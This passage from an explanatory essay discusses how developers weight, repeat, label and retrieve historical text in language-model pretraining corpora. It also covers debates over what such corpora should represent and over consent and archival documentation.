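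How a developer repeats the text also matters. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, training on each batch of documents several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. Repeating many documents a few times also works better than repeating a few documents many times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that relaxing a quality filter often worked better than repeating the best text. By the end of training, loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent of web pages and 2.80 with the top 1 percent. For old text, this suggests accepting somewhat worse transcriptions before adding more passes over the cleanest ones, although the flaws in a poor web page differ from those in a garbled newspaper transcription.

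All these studies mainly measured how well models predicted new text of the same kind, not whether they learned facts. Repeating text exposes a model to each fact more often, which can be enough for the model to learn it. A developer who cares about historical facts might therefore accept more passes than the loss figures alone would justify. However, the model may memorize the repeated wording without learning to use the fact in other contexts.

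### Why small trials can mislead

Developers often choose a mixture by running small trials and using the best one at full scale. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for scarce text. In the example above, a full run that was 10 percent old text would need ten passes through that text. A trial one-hundredth as long would use only 10 billion old tokens, without repeating any, so it would overstate how useful old text would be in the full run.

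Zhou and colleagues tested this with a small set of Wikipedia articles and abundant web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points when the trial was one-sixteenth as long as the full run. When they also cut the set of Wikipedia articles to one-sixteenth of its size, which kept the number of passes over it the same, the error fell to 10 points. For the trial with old text, the developer would need to use only 1 billion of the 100 billion tokens.

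### How automatic methods choose weights

Many developers now use software to set the weights. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced an influential method with three steps. A developer trains a small reference model on a default mixture. A second small model then trains while the software keeps adjusting the weights. Finally, the developer uses the average of those weights to train a large model. The adjustments depend on the second model's excess loss on each source:

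excess loss = (loss of the second model) − (loss of the reference model)

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(excess loss)

The software treats negative values as zero. A source with an excess loss of 0.3 has its weight multiplied by about 1.35 at that step, relative to a source with none. The method therefore gives more weight to text that the reference model predicts well and the second model doesn't yet.

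Xie and colleagues applied the method to the Pile, a corpus with 22 sources. One of these is PG-19, a set of Project Gutenberg books from before 1919. Its weight fell from 1.99 to 0.72 percent, while the weight of web pages rose from 11 to 61 percent. Excess loss can be small for text that is very hard to predict as well as for text that is very easy to predict. Garbled OCR would probably get a low weight because the reference model would also predict it badly. Text with obsolete spelling might get a low weight for the same reason if the reference model had trained on very little old text.

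Yet the large model trained with the new weights got better at predicting all 22 sources, including the old books. This is good evidence that a model doesn't always need a larger share of old text to predict old prose better, since much of what it learns from web pages carries over. It is weaker evidence about historical facts, which make up a small part of the text and have little effect on average loss.

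In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to predict loss from the mixture, and used it to search for the mixture that would give the lowest loss on web pages. They also compared the weights that different methods gave to the 17 sources of the Pile still available.

| Method | How it sets the weights | Share for PG-19 |
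|---|---|---|
| Human choice | The judgment of the Pile's developers | 2.5% |
| DoReMi | Excess loss on each source | 0.9% |
| Online mixing | Adjustments during the training run | 6.7% |
| RegMix | Predicted loss on web pages | 0.2% |

One method gives the old books in PG-19 more than 30 times as much weight as another does. *BiMix* (2024) lists further mixtures for the Pile, including four based on measures of entropy, which give PG-19 between 2.1 and 5.4 percent. Its version of the DoReMi mixture raises the share of PG-19 from 2.2 percent in the baseline to 2.9 percent. Automatic methods don't always reduce the share of old text, but nothing in their design keeps that share from falling. Results can also depend on technical choices. Liu and colleagues report that DoReMi's weight for web pages fell from 67 percent to below 20 percent when the small models had 1 billion parameters instead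 of 280 million.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the Olmo 3 developers used. The method predicts the average score on 52 tests of mathematics, code and question answering, and looks for the mixture of sources with the best predicted score. Unlike six earlier methods that Chen and colleagues reviewed, it limits how often a training run can repeat each source. A collection of old newspapers would get a large weight only if it raised scores on those tests, and most of what a model could learn from it about the 1850s would not raise them.

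RegMix can minimize loss on any text, so a developer could instead target a set of 1850s newspapers held back from training. Olmix needs about three small models for each group of documents, plus three more, so a corpus divided into 15 decades and five regions (75 groups) would require about 228, which is manageable. Dating the documents well enough to put them in the right groups would be harder.

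### Has anyone varied the share of old text?

None of these studies varied the share of old text in a modern corpus to measure what models learned about the past. The comparison of talkie with its modern twin covers only the two extremes, and Thomas and colleagues compared only crawls from 2013 or later.

Liu and colleagues varied the share of old books as a by-product of testing other mixtures. They trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on random mixtures of the Pile, one of which was 21.7 percent PG-19. The model trained on that mixture averaged 46.4 percent on 13 modern benchmarks, close to the middle of the 45.8 to 47.6 percent range for the first eight models. It did relatively well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scoring 31.5 percent when the same eight ranged from 26.9 to 31.6 percent. A large share of old books evidently didn't severely harm the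 model's performance on modern tasks. But one model can't show the effect of old books alone, because the shares of all the other sources differed too, and none of the benchmarks was designed to test knowledge of the past.

A better experiment would keep model size and training length constant and raise the share of old text from zero to perhaps 20 percent. One set of runs would repeat a fixed collection, and another would use a larger collection each time the share rose, to avoid repetition. Testing both sets of models on Chronologic and on a list of historical events would separate the benefit of a larger share from the harm from repeating text.

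### Date labels

Another option is to put the date of writing at the start of each document during training. Without a label, a model has to infer the period from the text, and when there are few clues, it tends to assume the most common period in the corpus. Suppose 1 percent of the uses of "computer" in a corpus mean a person who does sums. With no other clues, a well-trained model would give that meaning a probability of about 1 percent. Sampling the old documents ten times as often would raise this to about 9 percent. A label of 1853 could raise it to nearly 100 percent without repeating the old documents or making the model worse at answering questions about modern computers.

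Indirect evidence suggests that such information helps. GPT-5.4 did much worse on Chronologic's writing questions when given the wrong context descriptions, and Levchenko found that describing the period improved transcriptions. Neither result involved labels in training. The best current models can already closely match the style of a requested date, so labels might do little to improve style. They might help more with facts and opinions that changed over time, but this still needs testing.

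Labels need reliable dates of writing, which many scanned books and most web pages lack. A wrong label could do more harm than a missing one, because the model would learn to associate later ideas with an earlier year. Labeling by year alone would also give a bishop and a mill owner writing in 1853 the same label, so a developer would want to add the place and type of publication, and perhaps the price of a newspaper.

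A label doesn't make rare text more common. If the corpus has only a few documents from 1853, the model will learn what that year's label means mostly from them and from what it knows about nearby years. Labels and weights therefore work best together, and both depend on the same cataloguing.

### Retrieval from archives

A model can also search a collection when someone asks a question and read the documents it finds. This largely avoids the problem of frequency. A single report on the 1853 mill strike could be enough to answer a question about it, whereas one report in a training corpus of trillions of tokens would probably have no noticeable effect. In the French quiz study, web search greatly improved a small model's score. An archive can add newly scanned documents without anyone retraining the model, and a user can check the source.

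For specific historical facts, retrieval is probably more efficient than repeating old text in training. But it can't find documents that nobody has scanned, and it can miss scanned ones that contain transcription errors. A search for "Dorothy" won't find "Dor(|tliy" unless the software allows for such errors. The model also has to interpret what it finds, including whether a date refers to when a text was written or to the events it describes, a distinction most models got wrong on the Polish exams.

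Retrieval is less suited to questions about public opinion. The ten most relevant articles about a strike aren't a random sample of opinion, and the search software may favor long articles or clean transcriptions. Researchers could instead draw a random sample from each group of newspapers, have a model classify every sampled article, and weight the results by inverse probability. Suppose Liberal papers published 40 percent of all editorials on strikes but supply 50 percent of the scanned ones, and that 60 percent of Liberal editorials and 20 percent of the others supported the strikers. The scanned editorials would suggest 40 percent support, and weighting would correct this to 36 percent. The researchers could also use the effective sample size to calculate a margin of error, which they can't do if they only ask a model what it learned in training. The estimate would still cover only the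 opinions that editors published, which may differ from those of their readers.

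## Choosing what a corpus should represent

Weighting the scanned editorials so that Liberal papers supply 40 percent of them assumes that the mix newspapers published is the right one to aim for. A historian of public opinion might prefer a mix that matched the population, and a student of political argument might want each party's case in equal amounts. The mix someone aims for is the target distribution, and every set of weights needs one:

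weight of a stratum = its share of the target distribution / its share of the corpus

A developer with good dates and catalogue records can measure a stratum's share of the corpus, but has to decide what that share should be based on what the corpus is for. Using inverse-probability weighting also involves this decision, because the method aims to match the proportions of what was originally produced.

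A corpus can be "representative" in more than one sense. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the word foundational but ambiguous. Statisticians have argued since the late nineteenth century about how to choose a representative sample. In politics, a representative is someone who stands for others, which is different from a miniature of the whole. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Victorian newspapers are a good test case because the press directories list nearly the whole population of titles.

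### Three targets for newspapers

Beelen and colleagues measured how far the political mix of the British Newspaper Archive was from three different targets. The proportional target is the mix of titles in the directories, and the equal target gives every political category the same share. Their compromise raises the share of small categories without making them equal to the large ones. It gives each category a score, then scales the scores to add up to 100 percent:

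score = c / (N + c × p)

Here c is the number of titles in the category, N is the total number of titles, and p is a number the researcher chooses. If p is 0, the result is proportional. If p is very large, every score is close to 1/p, so the shares are nearly equal.

Suppose the directories listed 600 Liberal, 350 Conservative and 50 Radical titles. With p set to 10, the Radical score is 50 / 1,500, or 0.033, and the Liberal score is 600 / 7,000, or 0.086. Scaling the three scores to sum to 1 raises the Radical share from 5 to about 17 percent.

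| Target | Liberal | Conservative | Radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Compromise, p = 1 | 55.0% | 38.0% | 7.0% |
| Compromise, p = 10 | 43.5% | 39.5% | 16.9% |
| Compromise, p = 100 | 35.3% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Nothing in the newspapers determines p. Beelen and colleagues say that it depends on the researcher's assumptions and expectations.

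The proportional target accepts the biases of the press itself. Victorian newspapers had commercial reasons to reflect the views of people with property, and few catered to the working-class majority. A collection could also leave out every Radical paper and still look almost unbiased against this target. In the invented example, a collection that was 63 percent Liberal and 37 percent Conservative would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1, of only 0.03 from the proportional target, compared with 0.10 from the compromise with p = 10 and 0.20 from the equal target.

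The equal target depends heavily on how researchers define the categories. The directories contain about 120 political labels, which Beelen and colleagues reduced to seven. If a researcher split the 600 Liberal titles into 300 Whig titles and 300 others, the Liberals' combined share of the equal target would rise from a third to a half. Under the compromise with p = 10, the Radical share would fall from 17 to 13 percent. Only the proportional shares would stay the same. The compromise also gives any category with no titles a score of zero, so it can't represent a newspaper that laborers would have liked but nobody could afford to publish.

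Whether the same archive became more or less biased over the nineteenth century depends on the target. By the proportional measure, it became less representative in the 1860s, when the press was expanding rapidly, and improved from 1870. By the other two measures, bias across the four main political categories fell overall, and after 1900 the archive was closer to an equal mix than to a proportional one. The decline was modest when the researchers also included Radical papers and papers with no recorded politics. The proportional measure showed no overall bias against Radical papers, but the other two suggested that the archive had too few of them.

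Beelen and colleagues use the targets to diagnose bias and say their method isn't meant to correct it. One reason is that OCR errors are more common in some groups of newspapers than in others, so a collection with exactly the desired mix of titles would still have a different mix of readable text.

### One century, four targets

The choice of target matters even more when a corpus spans many centuries. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens to divide across the period from 1200 to the present. If every year counts equally, about 12 percent of the tokens would go to the thirteenth century.

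If every person counts equally, a century's share of the corpus depends on estimates of how many people were born in it. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates 12.8 billion births from 1200 to 1650 and 35.4 billion from 1200 to 2022. Spreading the first figure evenly over its 450 years gives the thirteenth century 2.8 billion births, or 8 percent of all births since 1200. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates only 14.8 billion births from 500 to 1500, which would make the century's share about 5 percent.

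The Population Reference Bureau estimates that there have been 117 billion births in all of human history, while Random Lives estimates 66 billion. The two sources differ mainly over birth rates. For 1200 to 1650, the bureau assumed 60 births a year per 1,000 people, while Random Lives used about 41. For earlier periods, the bureau assumed an average life expectancy of only 10 to 12 years, but Random Lives could find no documented population that had sustained one so low. The bureau thinks its figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

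If every manuscript or printed book counts equally, the thirteenth century makes up very little of the corpus. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimate that Western Europe's output grew by an average of about 1 percent a year over thirteen centuries. Their estimates rise from 769,000 manuscripts in the twelfth century to 1.76 million in the thirteenth (reproduced in Vikidia). By comparison, Western Europe produced some 3 million printed books in 1550 alone (quoted in Our World in Data). If output had continued to grow at 1 percent a year until now, the thirteenth century would account for 0.05 percent of everything produced since 1200. These figures count copies, so counting each work once would change the shares.

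A developer could also aim for what people today want to know about. The national histories on Wikipedia that Samoilenko and colleagues studied are a rough guide. The centuries from 1000 to 1799 each received an average of 2.5 to 5 percent of the year mentions in these articles. The thirteenth century must have received less than that average, since the articles rarely mention years before 1500. Page views would be a more direct measure, and *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* describes a collection of 137.6 billion views of articles on 51,465 historical figures.

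| What counts equally | Thirteenth century's share | Tokens out of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | 12% | 120 billion |
| Each person born | 5% to 8% | 50 to 80 billion |
| Each mention on Wikipedia today | Less than 5% | Less than 50 billion |
| Each manuscript or book produced | About 0.05% | About 0.5 billion |

The largest share is about 240 times the smallest. Collecting 120 billion tokens of thirteenth-century text is also impractical. If the average manuscript had 50,000 words, which is a guess, the manuscripts Western Europe produced in that century would have held about 88 billion words, and most of them were copies of existing works. Even with everything scribes wrote elsewhere, the surviving text would fall far short of 120 billion tokens without heavy repetition.

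The table also mixes the periods when texts were written with the periods they describe. Counts of manuscripts and books set a target for how much of the corpus should have been written in each period. Counts of Wikipedia mentions set a target for how much should be about each period, and a developer could meet that target for the Middle Ages with modern books. Counts of people could be used for either target, and the two choices would produce very different models.

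Matching a corpus to present-day use would appeal to a company that wants to answer its customers' questions, but the target depends on which customers it counts. *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (2014) compared 24 language editions and found that the Arabic and Persian ones gave prominence to more people from the sixth to the twelfth centuries than Western editions did. A target based on English readers would reduce coverage of the period that matters most to some other readers. Following present-day use would also tend to keep neglected subjects neglected, since people seldom look up events they have never heard of.

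### The dispute between Bode and Underwood

Literary historians have argued for years about whether they need to decide what a corpus should represent. Underwood, in *Distant reading and the blurry edges of genre*, warned against "fretting excessively" about whether a sample represents its period, because many interesting questions are about change over time. In an earlier blog post, Underwood noted that men published more books than women in the eighteenth century. A corpus could reproduce that imbalance or reflect the roughly equal numbers of men and women alive at the time, and Underwood saw merit in both. A collection with one copy of each title emphasizes what people wrote, while one that includes reprints comes closer to what they read and would give *Robinson Crusoe* about a hundred times the weight of a novel printed once. Underwood's solution was to build several collections and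 compare the results.

In *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, Underwood, Kimutis and Witte made seven lists from 210,305 HathiTrust volumes, including one with equal numbers of books by men and women and one of frequently reprinted titles. They then tested Heuser and Le-Khac's finding that a group of concrete words such as "hard" had become roughly twice as common in British novels over the nineteenth century. The broad trend was the same in all three lists they compared. One list mistakenly included some nonfiction (about 8 percent of the volumes) and children's books (5 percent), but removing them barely changed the trend.

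Underwood and colleagues also found that the share of fiction by women fell from a peak in the late nineteenth century and fully recovered only in the twenty-first. This pattern too was similar whether they counted every title equally or gave more weight to reprinted ones.

In *Why You Can't Model Away Bias* (2020), Bode argues that statistical analysis can't replace investigating how a collection came to exist. The article responds to a book in which Underwood found that women's share of fiction fell from about half in the late nineteenth century to about 20 percent by 1970. Because libraries might simply have bought fewer books by women, Underwood checked the result against four years of listings in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*, where the fall was even steeper. In a passage quoted in Teach Me Tonight's *Romance and Quantitative Literary Studies* (2023), Bode replies that the magazine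 listed almost nothing from Mills and Boon, the leading publisher of popular romances. Women wrote most of those books, and by Bode's account the genre was at its height from the 1950s to the 1970s, when women's share seemed to fall most.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose women wrote 20 of every 100 novels that libraries bought in 1970. Suppose also that for every 100 of those novels there were 40 romances that libraries did not buy, 36 of them by women. Women's share of all fiction would be 56 out of 140, or 40 percent, twice the library figure. Comparing samples would not reveal the error if they all left out romances, because each would put women's share at 20 percent.

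Bode used Australian data to estimate the effect and found that women's share might have stayed roughly flat through the 1960s, then fallen in the 1970s, though less sharply than Underwood had reported. Bode presents this estimate as one more sample, not as what actually happened. Teach Me Tonight, a blog about romance fiction, raises a fair doubt about the details. Harlequin published Mills and Boon's novels in North America, so an American magazine might have listed them under Harlequin's name, and the blog dates the American romance boom from 1972. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, but Bode is right that comparing samples can't reveal a bias they all share.

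The seven lists have this weakness because all of them come from HathiTrust, whose books are mostly from American academic libraries. Underwood and colleagues estimate that HathiTrust holds just over half of the nineteenth-century fiction that *Publishers Weekly* listed, and under a quarter of the twentieth-century fiction. They left out magazines and acknowledge that popular fiction is thinly covered. Agreement among the lists shows that a result doesn't depend much on how researchers choose from this library, but it is weaker evidence about books the library never had.

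This objection weakens the finding about women authors more than the finding about concrete words. Heuser and Le-Khac's collection didn't come from HathiTrust, and the trend in concrete words appeared in popular and obscure books alike. The missing novels could reverse that trend only if there were many of them and they showed the opposite one. The finding about women authors is easier to overturn, since adding one large genre written mostly by women would be enough.

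Underwood's argument therefore covers the direction of long-term changes found in every group a researcher can examine. Bode's covers totals and proportions, what people read, and any kind of writing missing from all the available collections. Their positions are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Bode read a draft of the report on the seven lists, and Underwood (2020), in *No Such Thing as Bad Publicity*, agreed that researchers can learn little about reading from a collection dated by first publication.

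For a language model, period style is probably a question of Underwood's kind. In the DoReMi experiments, a model got better at predicting old books even though they made up a smaller share of its training text. How many Victorians supported strikes is a question of Bode's kind, and nobody can answer it by choosing among existing scans. *The Power of Absence* (2024) similarly argues that bias in lending and health care algorithms comes partly from lives that nobody documented.

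A model developer also has less freedom than a literary historian, because a training run uses a single mixture, while Underwood can keep seven lists without choosing among them. The nearest equivalent would be to train several small models on different mixtures and compare their answers. The choice of target would clearly matter where the models disagreed, but they might still share a gap where they agreed.

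### Scanning what is missing

Digitizing newspapers to fill chosen gaps adds evidence, which reweighting can't do. Beelen and colleagues suggest that their compromise could guide new scanning as well as measure bias. Suppose libraries had scanned 200 of the 1,000 invented newspapers, including 10 of the 50 Radical ones. Scanning 29 more Radical titles would bring their share to 17 percent, the compromise target. Reweighting could reach the same share by counting each of the ten scanned titles about four times, but the repetition would give a model no new evidence to learn from. Reaching the equal target would require scanning 85 more Radical titles, and only 40 remain unscanned.

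Scanning more of everything also helps, though less and less. The British Newspaper Archive's political mix became more even as the archive grew, but most of that improvement came with roughly the first 550 titles.

The main objection is cost. Fetching 29 scattered titles is probably more expensive per page than scanning a whole shelf, and genealogy companies have little reason to pay for papers that few of their customers want. Beelen and colleagues note that commercial partnerships can let companies decide what to scan and can limit how others may use the results. A public archive that pays for its own scanning can choose differently, but its staff have to predict which gaps will matter unless they scan everything, as India's national archive set out to do.

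Another option is to use books that people have already digitized without permission. Mazières and Poibeau (2025) present MajinBook, a catalogue of more than 539,000 English-language books in shadow libraries, websites that share books without regard to copyright. The catalogue adds first publication dates, genres and reader ratings from Goodreads, and is intended partly to address the biases of collections such as HathiTrust. It could help with the shortage of twentieth-century books, but it is skewed toward files that were digital from the start and books with entries on Goodreads, so its selection reflects the preferences of recent readers rather than those of university librarians. The writers also never agreed to share their books, and the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not excuse pirated copies.

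### Treating a corpus as an archive

Desai and colleagues propose borrowing methods from archivists, who have long had to justify what they keep. They describe pretraining corpora as informal archives, because a few people decide what goes in and many others depend on the result. Corpora also outlast their original purpose. Researchers built BookCorpus, a set of books, to train a model that compared sentences, and Google later used it for BERT, an influential language model. So many people have copied C4 that its web pages from 2019 are unlikely to be lost.

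Their first recommendation is to document where text came from, with dates and version numbers, and to explain why developers included some sources and rejected others. They think this is worthwhile even when a company can't share the text. They also want better finding aids, the guides that archives provide to their collections. One example is the search tool for ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages that more than 1,000 researchers helped build. By contrast, OpenAI never released WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, and published only a list of its most common websites.

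Recording a reliable date, place and source for every document is especially useful when people disagree about what a corpus should represent. One developer can then weight the corpus by population and another by year, and a historian can check both. Users can't change the mixture after a model is trained, but they can use the records to find out what it was.

Archivists also offer an alternative to deleting offensive text. The developers of C4 removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist. A later study found that the filter missed much harmful language and disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American English. Archivists who keep colonial records often consult the people insulted in them, then mark or explain the language instead of destroying the document. A similar approach would suit old newspapers, since a filter that removed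 their racism would also remove evidence of how common it was.

These proposals have limits. Nobody can describe billions of web pages one by one, so most documentation would have to cover whole sources and the rules for filtering them. Companies also have competitive reasons for secrecy. Documentation doesn't add missing voices to a corpus, and absences are hard to document without something like the press directories to show what once existed. Desai and colleagues make their case by argument and analogy, and call for more research on how people use these corpora. No experiment has yet shown how much models' answers about the past would improve with better documentation.

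### Consent and community control

Desai and colleagues point out that most web-scale corpora contain text that developers collected without consent. A page can be public even though its author never expected a company to train on it. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. The developers of the Pile took it offline after a copyright complaint about one of its book collections, but people still use it. Removing a book from a corpus also does not change models already trained on it.

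The writers of historical records are usually dead, and the people with the strongest interest in those records may be their descendants or the community they came from. Desai and colleagues recommend involving such communities in deciding what counts as harmful, private or good enough to include. They acknowledge that this can burden marginalized groups with extra work to improve a product that someone else owns. Payment would compensate them for the work but wouldn't give them control over the product.

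Some communities may not want their records in a corpus. The Angolan villagers who kept old papers in wooden boxes might let a historian read them but refuse to let a company train on them. A developer who treats every missing document as a defect cannot respect that choice. Desai and colleagues suggest that models made of separate modules, each trained on a smaller dataset, could make community-run collections more practical. If a community could also withdraw its module, it would have more control than it has over text mixed into a single corpus, though people could still copy whatever it had released.
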